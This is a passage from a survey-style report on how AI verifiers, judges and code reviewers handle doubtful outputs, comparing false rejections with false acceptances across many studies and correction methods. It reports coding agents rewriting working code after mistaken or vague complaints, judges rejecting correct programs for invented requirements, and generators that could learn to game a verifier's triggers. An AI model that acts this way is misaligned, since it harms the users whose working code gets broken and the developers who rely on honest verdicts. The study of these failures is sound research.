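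The labeling instructions had already settled some doubtful cases. A neutral step had to be correct and contain only computations that were easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress. All other steps were negative, including correct ones that were hard to check.

A strict labeling rule can build invented faults into the training data. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers for proofs in ordinary language, using labels that depend on whether the proof checker Lean accepts a formal version of each step. In one example, a step that used a true fact about divisibility was labeled "incorrect" because its formal version named the fact in a way that the software library did not accept.

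*LeanPRM* also marks the first unjustified step as the error, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints, the verifier flagged a step before the benchmark's first error 158, then 236, then 379 times. According to the paper, the different labeling rules probably explain most of the gap, but it did not test this directly.

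### What helps a code verifier learn

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, examined which parts of reinforcement learning matter when training code verifiers. Their verifiers read two to five programs, without running them, and pick the one that passes every test. The researchers trained models of three sizes with the full method and with one part removed or reduced. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets, where random guessing would score about 32%:

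| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning instead of long | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Examples collected in advance, not fresh attempts | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Learning only from right choices | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Fresh attempts mattered most for the smallest model and long reasoning for the largest. Learning from wrong choices as well as right ones helped at every size. Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the full method's token limit, which was four times that of the short version. With equal limits, the largest model's advantage from the long-reasoning style shrank from 26 points to 8. OpenAI found that giving its deployed code reviewer a larger budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms.

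Nearly right programs remained difficult to judge. The largest model with the full method chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, but only 66.8% when they passed 70% to 90%. It was harder to mislead with superficial changes, such as a comment declaring a wrong program correct, and still scored 83.7% on a test set with such changes.

These verifiers never needed a default verdict, because the prompt guaranteed that exactly one of the five programs was right. A verifier that rated all five as doubtful still had to choose one. The results therefore can't show whether it would reject five wrong programs, which a generator may well produce on a hard problem, or find fault with five right ones.

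### Which studies measured a generator

Only two of the main studies trained a generator with the verifier they developed:

| Study | What it trained | What it measured about the generator |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | critic | nothing |
| Kirchner and colleagues | verifier and generator | accuracy, and how well people could check its solutions |
| Shao and colleagues | verifier, meta-verifier and generator | quality of its proofs and self-assessments |
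| Lightman and colleagues | reward model | nothing beyond choosing among its solutions |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | verifier | nothing |

Neither study isolates the effect of a critic's default verdict. Kirchner and colleagues compared different rewards, but their verifier did not report faults. Shao and colleagues did not compare generators trained with and without meta-verification, so their results don't show that fewer invented faults led to the better proofs.

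McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that would come closer: collecting separate training data and training a separate model for each balance between missed and invented faults. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator. They noted that it might not, because a critic can add consistent biases of its own to the labels.

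## What has AI code review shown?

AI code reviewers often report faults in correct code, especially when they cannot run it. Companies that deploy these reviewers have made them comment less, because they expect developers to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. Coding agents tend to change working code when someone complains about it. Studies of deployed reviewers cannot show whether false alarms in training also change how a generator writes.

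A false alarm here is a fault reported in good code, so it is a false rejection.

### Judges that reject correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether language models can tell, without running a program, if it does what its description asks. They paired each of over 700 Python tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a brief explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain any "no" and then write a corrected program.

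The longer prompts made GPT-4o far stricter:

| Prompt | HumanEval: buggy accepted | HumanEval: correct rejected | MBPP: buggy accepted | MBPP: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| With explanation | 0% | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% |
| With explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% | near 0% | 87.9% |

On MBPP, the longest prompt prevented about 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections, or 14 for each false acceptance prevented. Youden's J fell from 0.60 to about 0.12, so the verdicts were also much less informative about which programs were correct.

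Asking for an explanation was enough to cause the rejections. The written explanations cannot have caused them, because the prompts asked for the verdict first. The longest prompt also asked for extra work only after a "no", which may have suggested that the user expected to hear about faults.

False rejections rose between the shortest and the longest prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks, and false acceptances usually fell. The other models mostly shifted less than GPT-4o. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%. Asking only for an explanation made Mistral Small 3.1 more lenient on HumanEval.

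Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main reason. Four reasons covered 87% of them:

- **Faulty logic (48.2%).** The model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an example that could prove it.
- **An invented requirement (14.1%).** The model faulted the program for not doing something the description never asked for.
- **A boundary error (13.2%).** The model claimed, for example, that the program should use "less than or equal" instead of "less than".
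- **A misread description (11.7%).**

Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's explanations sometimes contradicted its verdicts. Another GPT-4o judge found 61 such cases, and in 93% of them GPT-4o had rejected the program while describing it as correct. When models rightly rejected a buggy program, their explanations described the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75%. A programmer who followed an explanation that gave the wrong kind of bug could change the wrong line.

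To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix through tests. If both passed and behaved the same way, the fix was unnecessary and they changed the verdict to "yes". This and similar rules cut average false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. The improvement probably overstates what a developer would gain, because the tests included the benchmark's own, and a developer with tests that good could use them instead of the judge.

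These rates do not describe current models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The programs were also short. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model may reject a reference solution because the description has another plausible reading.

### Reviewers that break working code

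More recent models also change programs that were already correct. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 medium and hard programming problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and was instructed to return the draft if it was correct and an improved version if it was not.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Correct afterwards |
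|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts and made Claude's worse. This was partly because only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, while 106 were already correct. As with judges, the balance of errors depends on how often the generator is right, so a reviewer that helps a weak generator can harm a strong one. GPT-5.5 also broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts, compared with 7% of its own.

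The samples are small. The drop from 106 to 96 only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the difference between the two mixed pairings (104 versus 96) could be due to chance.

### What a comment is worth

Deployed reviewers usually comment on a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues check before merging them into a project. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Their methods drew on CriticGPT, which was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In their tests, giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

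They want the reviewer's findings to maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Someone has to check every comment, right or wrong, so the cost of checking applies in full. For a realistic figure, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) puts the time to check one false alarm at 10 to 20 minutes on average. That figure comes from the technology company Tencent and concerns conventional bug-finding programs. Suppose checking takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 30 because the author makes a needless change:

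| Finding | Chance of being right | Minutes saved if right | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crash for customers | 30% | 300 | 90 − 15 − 21 = +54 |
| Possible minor slowdown | 80% | 20 | 16 − 15 − 6 = −5 |
| Typo in a code comment | 100% | 5 | 5 − 15 − 0 = −10 |

By this formula, a reviewer should report a suspected serious fault even if the suspicion is probably wrong, but should not report a trivial fault even if it is certainly there. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a trivial fault is a typo in someone's personal research notebook. The formula therefore implies a different confidence threshold for each kind of finding.

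They accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning that the reviewer misses some bugs it could have caught, in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. Developers can use written guidelines to adjust this balance, from reporting only critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

Tencent's tools are set the opposite way, to favor catching every potential bug, and 90% of their alarms are false. At 15 minutes per alarm, people spend about two and a half hours checking alarms for each real bug they find. Under the assumptions above, reporting an alarm that has a 10% chance of being right is worthwhile only if the bug would waste more than seven hours. That may well be true of software with very many users.

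At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. But the figures don't count the bugs it missed, and missed bugs are a real risk because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

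Whether an author changes the code after a comment is also imperfect evidence of whether the comment was right. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed mistaken until an hour of close study showed that the reviewer was right, and a hurried author would have dismissed them.

### What developers do with the comments

Other field studies count different things, so their results are hard to compare:

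| Reviewer | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | comment threads marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | comment threads marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | comment threads marked as resolved | 54.8% |

The CodeRabbit figure comes from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to and discussed the remaining 7.3% with colleagues. But the study covers only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments, because the rest had no reply. Developers may be more likely to answer a comment they disagree with than one they simply follow, so the true acceptance rate would then be higher.

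Lin and colleagues also examined why developers rejected comments, using GPT-5.1 to apply categories they had developed by hand. False alarms made up 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all comments with a reply. In another 42.0% of rejections, the comment was valid but the developer preferred the code as it was. One developer, for example, had left out error handling on purpose because the code was a prototype. A reviewer cannot see such intentions in the code, so better bug detection alone would not prevent these rejections. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point per month over the study's two years.

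The figures for Copilot, Cursor and Codex come from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), who collected 54,713 comments from Python projects. These rates may overstate how many comments were useful, because a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. They may also understate it, because developers sometimes accept advice without marking the thread. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that this had happened in 114 of them. In another 112 the developers defended a deliberate design, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong.

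Only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, but this does not show that false alarms are why developers left the rest unanswered. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to lead to action, and long comments were less likely to, so the effort of responding probably matters too.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) link noisy reviews to abandoned pull requests. In their sample, projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by bots and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They also searched the bots' comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words about serious problems. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words. The study has no matching count for merged pull requests, so it cannot show that abandoned ones had noisier reviews. People may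 also have skipped the pull requests they cared about least, which could help explain the gap in merge rates.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with an explicit permissive default. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried a simple prompt, which produced vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist. Its current system uses up to seven specialized reviewers, whose prompts list what not to report, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then drops speculative findings and checks the source code when a finding is uncertain. A merge can go ahead with a single warning but not with a critical finding.

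In its first month, Cloudflare's system made 131,246 reviews with about 1.2 findings each. Engineers used an emergency override on 0.6% of merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. That low rate is weak evidence of approval, because fewer than 5% of the findings were critical and engineers seldom had a block to override. Cloudflare gives no rate of false alarms or missed bugs. It warns, from experience rather than measurement, that developers will "immediately learn to ignore" a stream of speculative warnings. Testing this would require following the same developers while the rate of false alarms changed, and none of these field studies did that.

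The way a study scores reviews with no suggestions can also make a reviewer look better than it is. Wang and Smith (2026) report in *The Verification Stack* that the review bot from their company, OpenHands, is approaching human precision, where precision is the share of suggestions that end up in the final code. They count a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a bot that never commented would score 100%.

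### What coding agents do with false alarms

OpenHands also offers a loop in which a coding agent fixes whatever the reviewers report and resubmits its work until everything passes. A developer can ignore a false alarm, but an agent in this loop has to recognize that the complaint is mistaken, and current agents are not good at this.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested Google's Gemini models with simulated users who sometimes complained about working code without naming a case that failed. On one set of coding tasks, four models edited files after 56% to 80% of these mistaken complaints. Most of the edits broke nothing that the tests could detect, but the newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, broke a working requirement after 7.9% of the complaints.

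In a simpler experiment, the models assessed whether a fixed piece of code met each of its requirements, received a complaint with no details, and assessed the code again. Their confidence fell by about as much for requirements the code met as for those it did not. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met.

Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for them and its confidence before it reads the complaint. In a test with finished reports and calculations, the timing made a large difference:

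| Agent's record | Good drafts spoiled after a mistaken complaint, out of 75 | Flawed drafts fixed after a valid one, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 24 |
| Written after reading the complaint | 34 | 24 |
| Written before reading it | 9 | 23 |

Simply telling an agent to stand firm worked less well. When the coding work was unfinished, such instructions led Gemini 3.5 Flash to leave the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports. The complaints came from simulated users, not AI reviewers. Real reviewers usually name a specific fault, which could make a false alarm easier to disprove or more persuasive.

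Agents also keep editing when nobody reports a fault. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to refactor small, clean programs, that is, to improve their structure without changing what they do. A simulated developer repeated the request ten times and never said what to improve. Standard measures of code quality improved mainly in the first round, yet the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. In the most extreme case, the edits before an agent first stopped added up to 31 times the size of the original program.

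Jiang and colleagues designed this user to be unreasonably demanding, so the numbers do not apply to ordinary work. But a reviewer that always finds one more fault would put similar pressure on an agent, which would keep rewriting correct code until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out.

### Whether a training verifier can be stricter

Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same verifier for training and for review. During training, they want automatic checks to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms as a result, since these take up no reviewer's time. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the user wanted. A deployed reviewer often does have to infer this, because real projects have incomplete descriptions and changing conventions. Developers stop trusting a reviewer that is wrong too often.

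This agrees with the training experiments in which systematic false acceptances did more lasting damage than false rejections. But if a verifier keeps rejecting correct code for the same invented reason, the generator can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection.

Suppose a training verifier rejects any function that does not check its inputs, even when the task doesn't require it. Only correct programs that happen to include the checks then pass, so the generator learns to add them everywhere, including where they only make the code longer. Jin and Chen found that invented requirements were the second most common reason for false rejections, but they did not report whether a judge tends to invent the same requirements repeatedly.

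Trębacz and colleagues warn of this kind of danger, saying that a generator that over-optimizes for the training reward may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". They don't measure this risk, for example by comparing generators trained with stricter and more lenient verifiers. They also give no evidence that over-sensitive checks are harmless in training.

The field studies and agent experiments don't show how a reviewer's verdicts shape what a generator learns, because none of them trained a generator on those verdicts. When a developer ignores CodeRabbit, only the developer's behavior changes. When a Gemini agent rewrites working code after a complaint, it is responding to text in its context, and Bui could largely prevent this with different instructions. A habit learned in training would also appear in work that no reviewer sees.

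Developers' reactions could still reach a generator indirectly. Trębacz describes reactions to comments, and the code changes that follow them, as possible extra training signals. A company that used these signals would need a default verdict for comments that nobody answers. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, nobody answered 93% of the unresolved comments. Counting silence as rejection would teach the reviewer to comment less, even when developers had overlooked a real bug.

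## How can the default be chosen, or avoided?

If the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, a developer can choose the default by comparing how harmful it is to accept a bad output with how harmful it is to reject a good one. The developer can also avoid forcing a verdict on doubtful outputs by looking for more evidence, asking people, or leaving those outputs out of training. The generator gets no feedback on outputs that are left out.

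### Setting the cut by cost

Let A be the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it loses (1 − p)A on average and rejecting it loses pR. Accepting is therefore better when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which is the same as

p > A / (A + R)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. A program that handles payments might use A = 9 and R = 1, because a bug does far more harm than another attempt. A brainstorming tool might use A = 1 and R = 3, because a person will sort through the ideas anyway.

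| | A = 9, R = 1 | A = 1, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Average loss at p = 0.8, accept / reject | 1.8 / 0.8 (reject) | 0.2 / 2.4 (accept) |
| Average loss at p = 0.3, accept / reject | 6.3 / 0.3 (reject) | 0.7 / 0.9 (accept) |

The rule also applies when the judge can't tell anything from an output about whether it is correct. The best estimate of the probability that it is correct is then the generator's accuracy on similar questions. At 60% accuracy, the judge should reject such outputs under the first pair of losses and accept them under the second. At 95%, it should accept them under both, so the right default can change as the generator improves.

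In training, the rule is incomplete because it ignores how a verdict changes later outputs. Suppose a calibrated judge gives each of 100 answers a 0.92 probability of being correct, and the eight wrong ones all contain an invented citation. With A = 9 and R = 1, accepting all 100 loses 72 and rejecting them loses 92, so the rule accepts them. If the generator then learns to invent citations until 40 of 100 such answers are wrong, accepting loses 360 and rejecting loses only 60. But the judge may still report 0.92, in which case the rule would keep accepting them.

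Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that such a drift is plausible. One verifier that had no reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one. These figures come from different generators, not from different stages of a training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training.

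The rule can also remove the training signal. If false acceptances carry a small enough penalty, the rule accepts every answer in a group, and all advantages are zero. To find the best cutoff for training, a developer would have to train generators at several cutoffs and compare them on labeled questions. That cutoff may differ from the best one for deployment, which is one reason Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate verifiers.

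### When real failures are rare

If bad responses are rare enough, most of the responses that even an accurate judge rejects will be good. For example, if 100 of a million responses contain a serious fault, a judge that rejects all 100 and 1% of the good responses will reject about 10,100 in total, and 99% of those rejections will be wrong.

MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, had this problem. Its judges look for faults such as unsafe advice, factual errors and excessive praise, and analysts review the responses they flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of those flags.

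The company changed three things:

- **Unanimous votes.** A judge runs up to five times on the same response, depending on the fault, and flags it only if every run finds a failure. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost low.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the fault, new wording told the judge to pass a response if the violation was debatable, to fail it only if the fault dominated, or to assess it as a whole instead of failing it on a single checklist item.
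- **Different models.** The team chose the judge model separately for each kind of fault.

The first two changes make the default more permissive. The table shows the results for 21 judges on 2,482 artificial test cases, and on a separate set of 570 severe failures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

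Before the changes, a flagged response had a 99.4% chance of being fine. By the cost rule, rejecting it made sense only if a missed failure was at least 166 times as bad as a false alarm. Afterwards, a missed failure only had to be about as bad as a false alarm.

These numbers probably overstate how well the new system performs, because the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 cases. The severe failures were also deliberately obvious, so they cannot show how many borderline failures the judges now miss. If each run catches a borderline failure 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five runs catch it only 17% of the time. Cases on which the runs disagree go to a lower-priority queue, where people can still look at them. Rohlfs and colleagues say this arrangement would not suit a system that blocks harmful messages before users see them.

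MagicSchool did not train a generator on these verdicts. If it had, and the judge rejected one answer in a group of eight, the advantage formula would have given that answer −2.65 and the others +0.38. Because real failures were so rare, almost all of the large penalties would have fallen on good answers. The generator could also have learned to avoid whatever triggered them. One of the old rubrics failed any response with three or more phrases of praise in a short span, even if the response also gave a student specific corrections. A generator trained on it might have stopped encouraging students. The new rubrics, by contrast, would not penalize mild or debatable faults.

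### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* proposes a way to resolve some doubtful cases and send the rest to people. It has three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict without outside help. The verdict stands if the judge's uncertainty, computed from its probabilities for "true" and "false", is low enough.
2. If it isn't, the system searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge then tries again, with a separate limit on its uncertainty.
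3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the answer for human review.

The developer sets a maximum error rate, such as 20%, and tests pairs of uncertainty limits on about 1,000 labeled answers. For each pair, a standard formula gives an upper bound on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. The system uses the pair that produces the most verdicts while keeping this bound under the maximum. If a pair makes 80 errors in 500 verdicts, its observed error rate is 16% and the bound is about 19%, so it qualifies. A pair with 8 errors in 50 verdicts has the same observed rate, but it fails because the smaller sample raises the bound to about 27%.

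The table shows how often a Qwen3-8B judge gave a verdict on answers from a generator of the same model:

| Question set | No search, 20% maximum | Search, 20% maximum | Search, 10% maximum | Search, 5% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

Average observed error rates stayed at or below the maximum for every judge, generator and question set. The mathematical guarantee covers only a pair of limits fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs weakens it, but the paper offers a more cautious version that corrects for this. Another language model produced the labels by comparing answers with references, so the error rates are relative to that model's grading.

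Searching takes time and doesn't always help. In 14% to 29% of cases, it made the judge less certain. The study also did not include the human review, which could be expensive. At a 5% maximum, people would have to check 88% of the TriviaQA answers and all of the others in the table.

The method is harder to use in training. Its guarantee requires recalibration whenever the generator changes, and training changes the generator at every step. The maximum also counts both kinds of error equally, which amounts to setting A equal to R. All of the permitted errors could therefore be false acceptances.

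A developer who could not afford human review might leave the abstentions out of training. At a 10% maximum, the generator would then get feedback on most of its TriviaQA answers but almost none of its HotpotQA answers, which require combining several facts. Replacing the missing verdicts with the generator's majority vote, as Yue and Vance did for whole datasets, would not help on questions the generator consistently gets wrong.

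### Dropping answers that divide the judges

Disagreement between judges is another sign of doubt. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used it to decide which answers to leave out while training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions. The model answered each question eight times, and two judges rated every answer against a rubric. On a scale from 1 to 5, the method works as follows:

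1. It divides the difference between the two ratings by 4, the largest possible difference.
2. If the result is above a threshold, it replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps from the same group.
3. The dropped answer's advantage is then zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

With a threshold of 0.3, an answer rated 4 and 3 stays in, and an answer rated 5 and 2 drops out. The best version also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. These are the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations:

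| Judges used in training | All answers kept | Disagreements dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the best single judge | 33.9 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by certainty | 33.0 | 36.4 |

On science questions, the best version scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

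The medical results may depend partly on chance. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 with no answers dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped and 33.0 with 5% dropped. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would lower the score when dropping 5% raises it. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

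With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the method cost $4.46 for a run with 6,400 answers. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and led to a lower score.

Many of the dropped answers were probably not ambiguous. In four further runs, the method dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek had. One question asked whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden. The rubric required the answer to say no, but the model's answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

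Dropping that answer prevented a false acceptance, but it also discarded a correct rejection, so the generator got no penalty for an obvious mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that the same could happen when only one judge notices a safety problem. They tried reusing dropped answers later in training, but this didn't work. Answers that both judges wrongly accept stay in training, and these shared errors are common among AI judges.

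Leaving answers out also doesn't preserve the generator's original behavior on similar questions, because what it learns from other questions carries over. Yue and Vance saw this when Llama withheld some former capitals even though the verifier had accepted all its correct answers about them.

### Learning only from reliable rejections

Some verifiers are reliable in only one direction. If a program fails a valid test, it is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may be wrong too. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this difference on answers from Qwen3-4B:

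| Task | Verifier | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 100% | 21% |
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 100% | 65% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and constraint checks | 100% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (math) | the model itself, looking for errors | 96% | 46% |

Ordinary training would reward every accepted answer, including the wrong ones. Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, treats accepted answers as unlabeled and learns only from rejections. For each rejected answer, it computes Δ, the logarithm of the answer's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The loss is

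(2/β) × log(1 + exp(βΔ))

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The slope of this loss is 1 when Δ is 0 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was originally. Training therefore pushes hard against a rejected answer at first and then eases off.

NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 8 of 16 answers pass, each rejected answer has a weight of 0.5. If only 2 pass, the weight is 0.125. If none pass, the group has no effect, because rejections alone don't show which other answers should become more likely.

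The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Attempts | Before training | Ordinary training | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts, but barely improved its first attempts. On another programming benchmark, first attempts were slightly worse than before training. A user who wants one answer would be better off with ordinary training. To benefit from NOPO, the user needs a way to pick the right program out of many, which the original verifier could not reliably do.

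Doubtful answers stay in the group unlabeled, so the generator never learns which of them are right. A wrong program that passes the tests gets no direct reward, but the generator can still become more likely to produce it as it becomes less likely to produce rejected programs.

The method also needs rejections that are trustworthy and frequent. A rule that compares math answers with a reference may meet neither condition. *TinyV* found that such rules reject many right answers, and NOPO would suppress those answers unless a second model rechecked them. When Qwen3-8B served as verifier on OlympiadBench, it rejected only 9% of its own wrong answers, and ordinary training did slightly better than NOPO.

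### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a "backward" and a "forward" correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction needs both acceptance rates, a for right answers and b for wrong ones. It replaces the verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

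(r − b) / (a − b)

This has the same form as the correction for a reported pass rate. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer gets about 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. When a and b are close, the corrected values become extreme, so a single mistaken verdict can have a large effect. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, they are +5 and −5.

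The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. If that rate is 10%, the developer can use weights of +0.1 for accepted answers and −0.9 for rejected ones. Right answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Wrong answers average less than 0 as long as the verifier accepts them less often than right ones, and they average −0.6 if it accepts 30% of them. Training therefore favors right answers even if the developer doesn't know how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. Developers can estimate the false rejection rate during training by having a small model recheck some of the rejections.

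The backward correction only shifts and rescales the scores, so the advantage formula in group-relative training would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi say both methods therefore apply their correction after computing the advantage. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a similar correction and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in math with reward models whose error rates it estimated from labeled answers.

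These corrections assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every question, which is not true when the answer key is wrong for some of them. Suppose the key is right for 70% of questions, and for the other 30% it contains the wrong answer that the generator tends to give. On average, a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, so the backward correction gives accepted answers 1.75 and rejected ones −0.75. On the questions with a wrong key, the wrong answer therefore gets 1.75 and the right answer gets −0.75. No correction based only on the average rates can reverse the rewards for these questions without changing the others.

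*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* confirmed the problem in an experiment where half of the reference answers were wrong. The forward correction did not consistently improve on ordinary training, even when it used the true error rates. It and four other modified training methods all scored at least three points below ordinary training with correct references.

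The wrong references were especially harmful because they were the model's own earlier mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the generator can produce an answer that matches it. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so when all references were wrong, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones.

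*Noisy Data is Destructive* also tested human errors, using 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Such datasets contain many errors, partly because the questions are ambiguous. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, which changed 372 of the examples. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected examples. Checking each example by hand took far more work than adjusting the reward, but it gave the generator usable feedback on questions that the other methods would have left out or scored wrongly.
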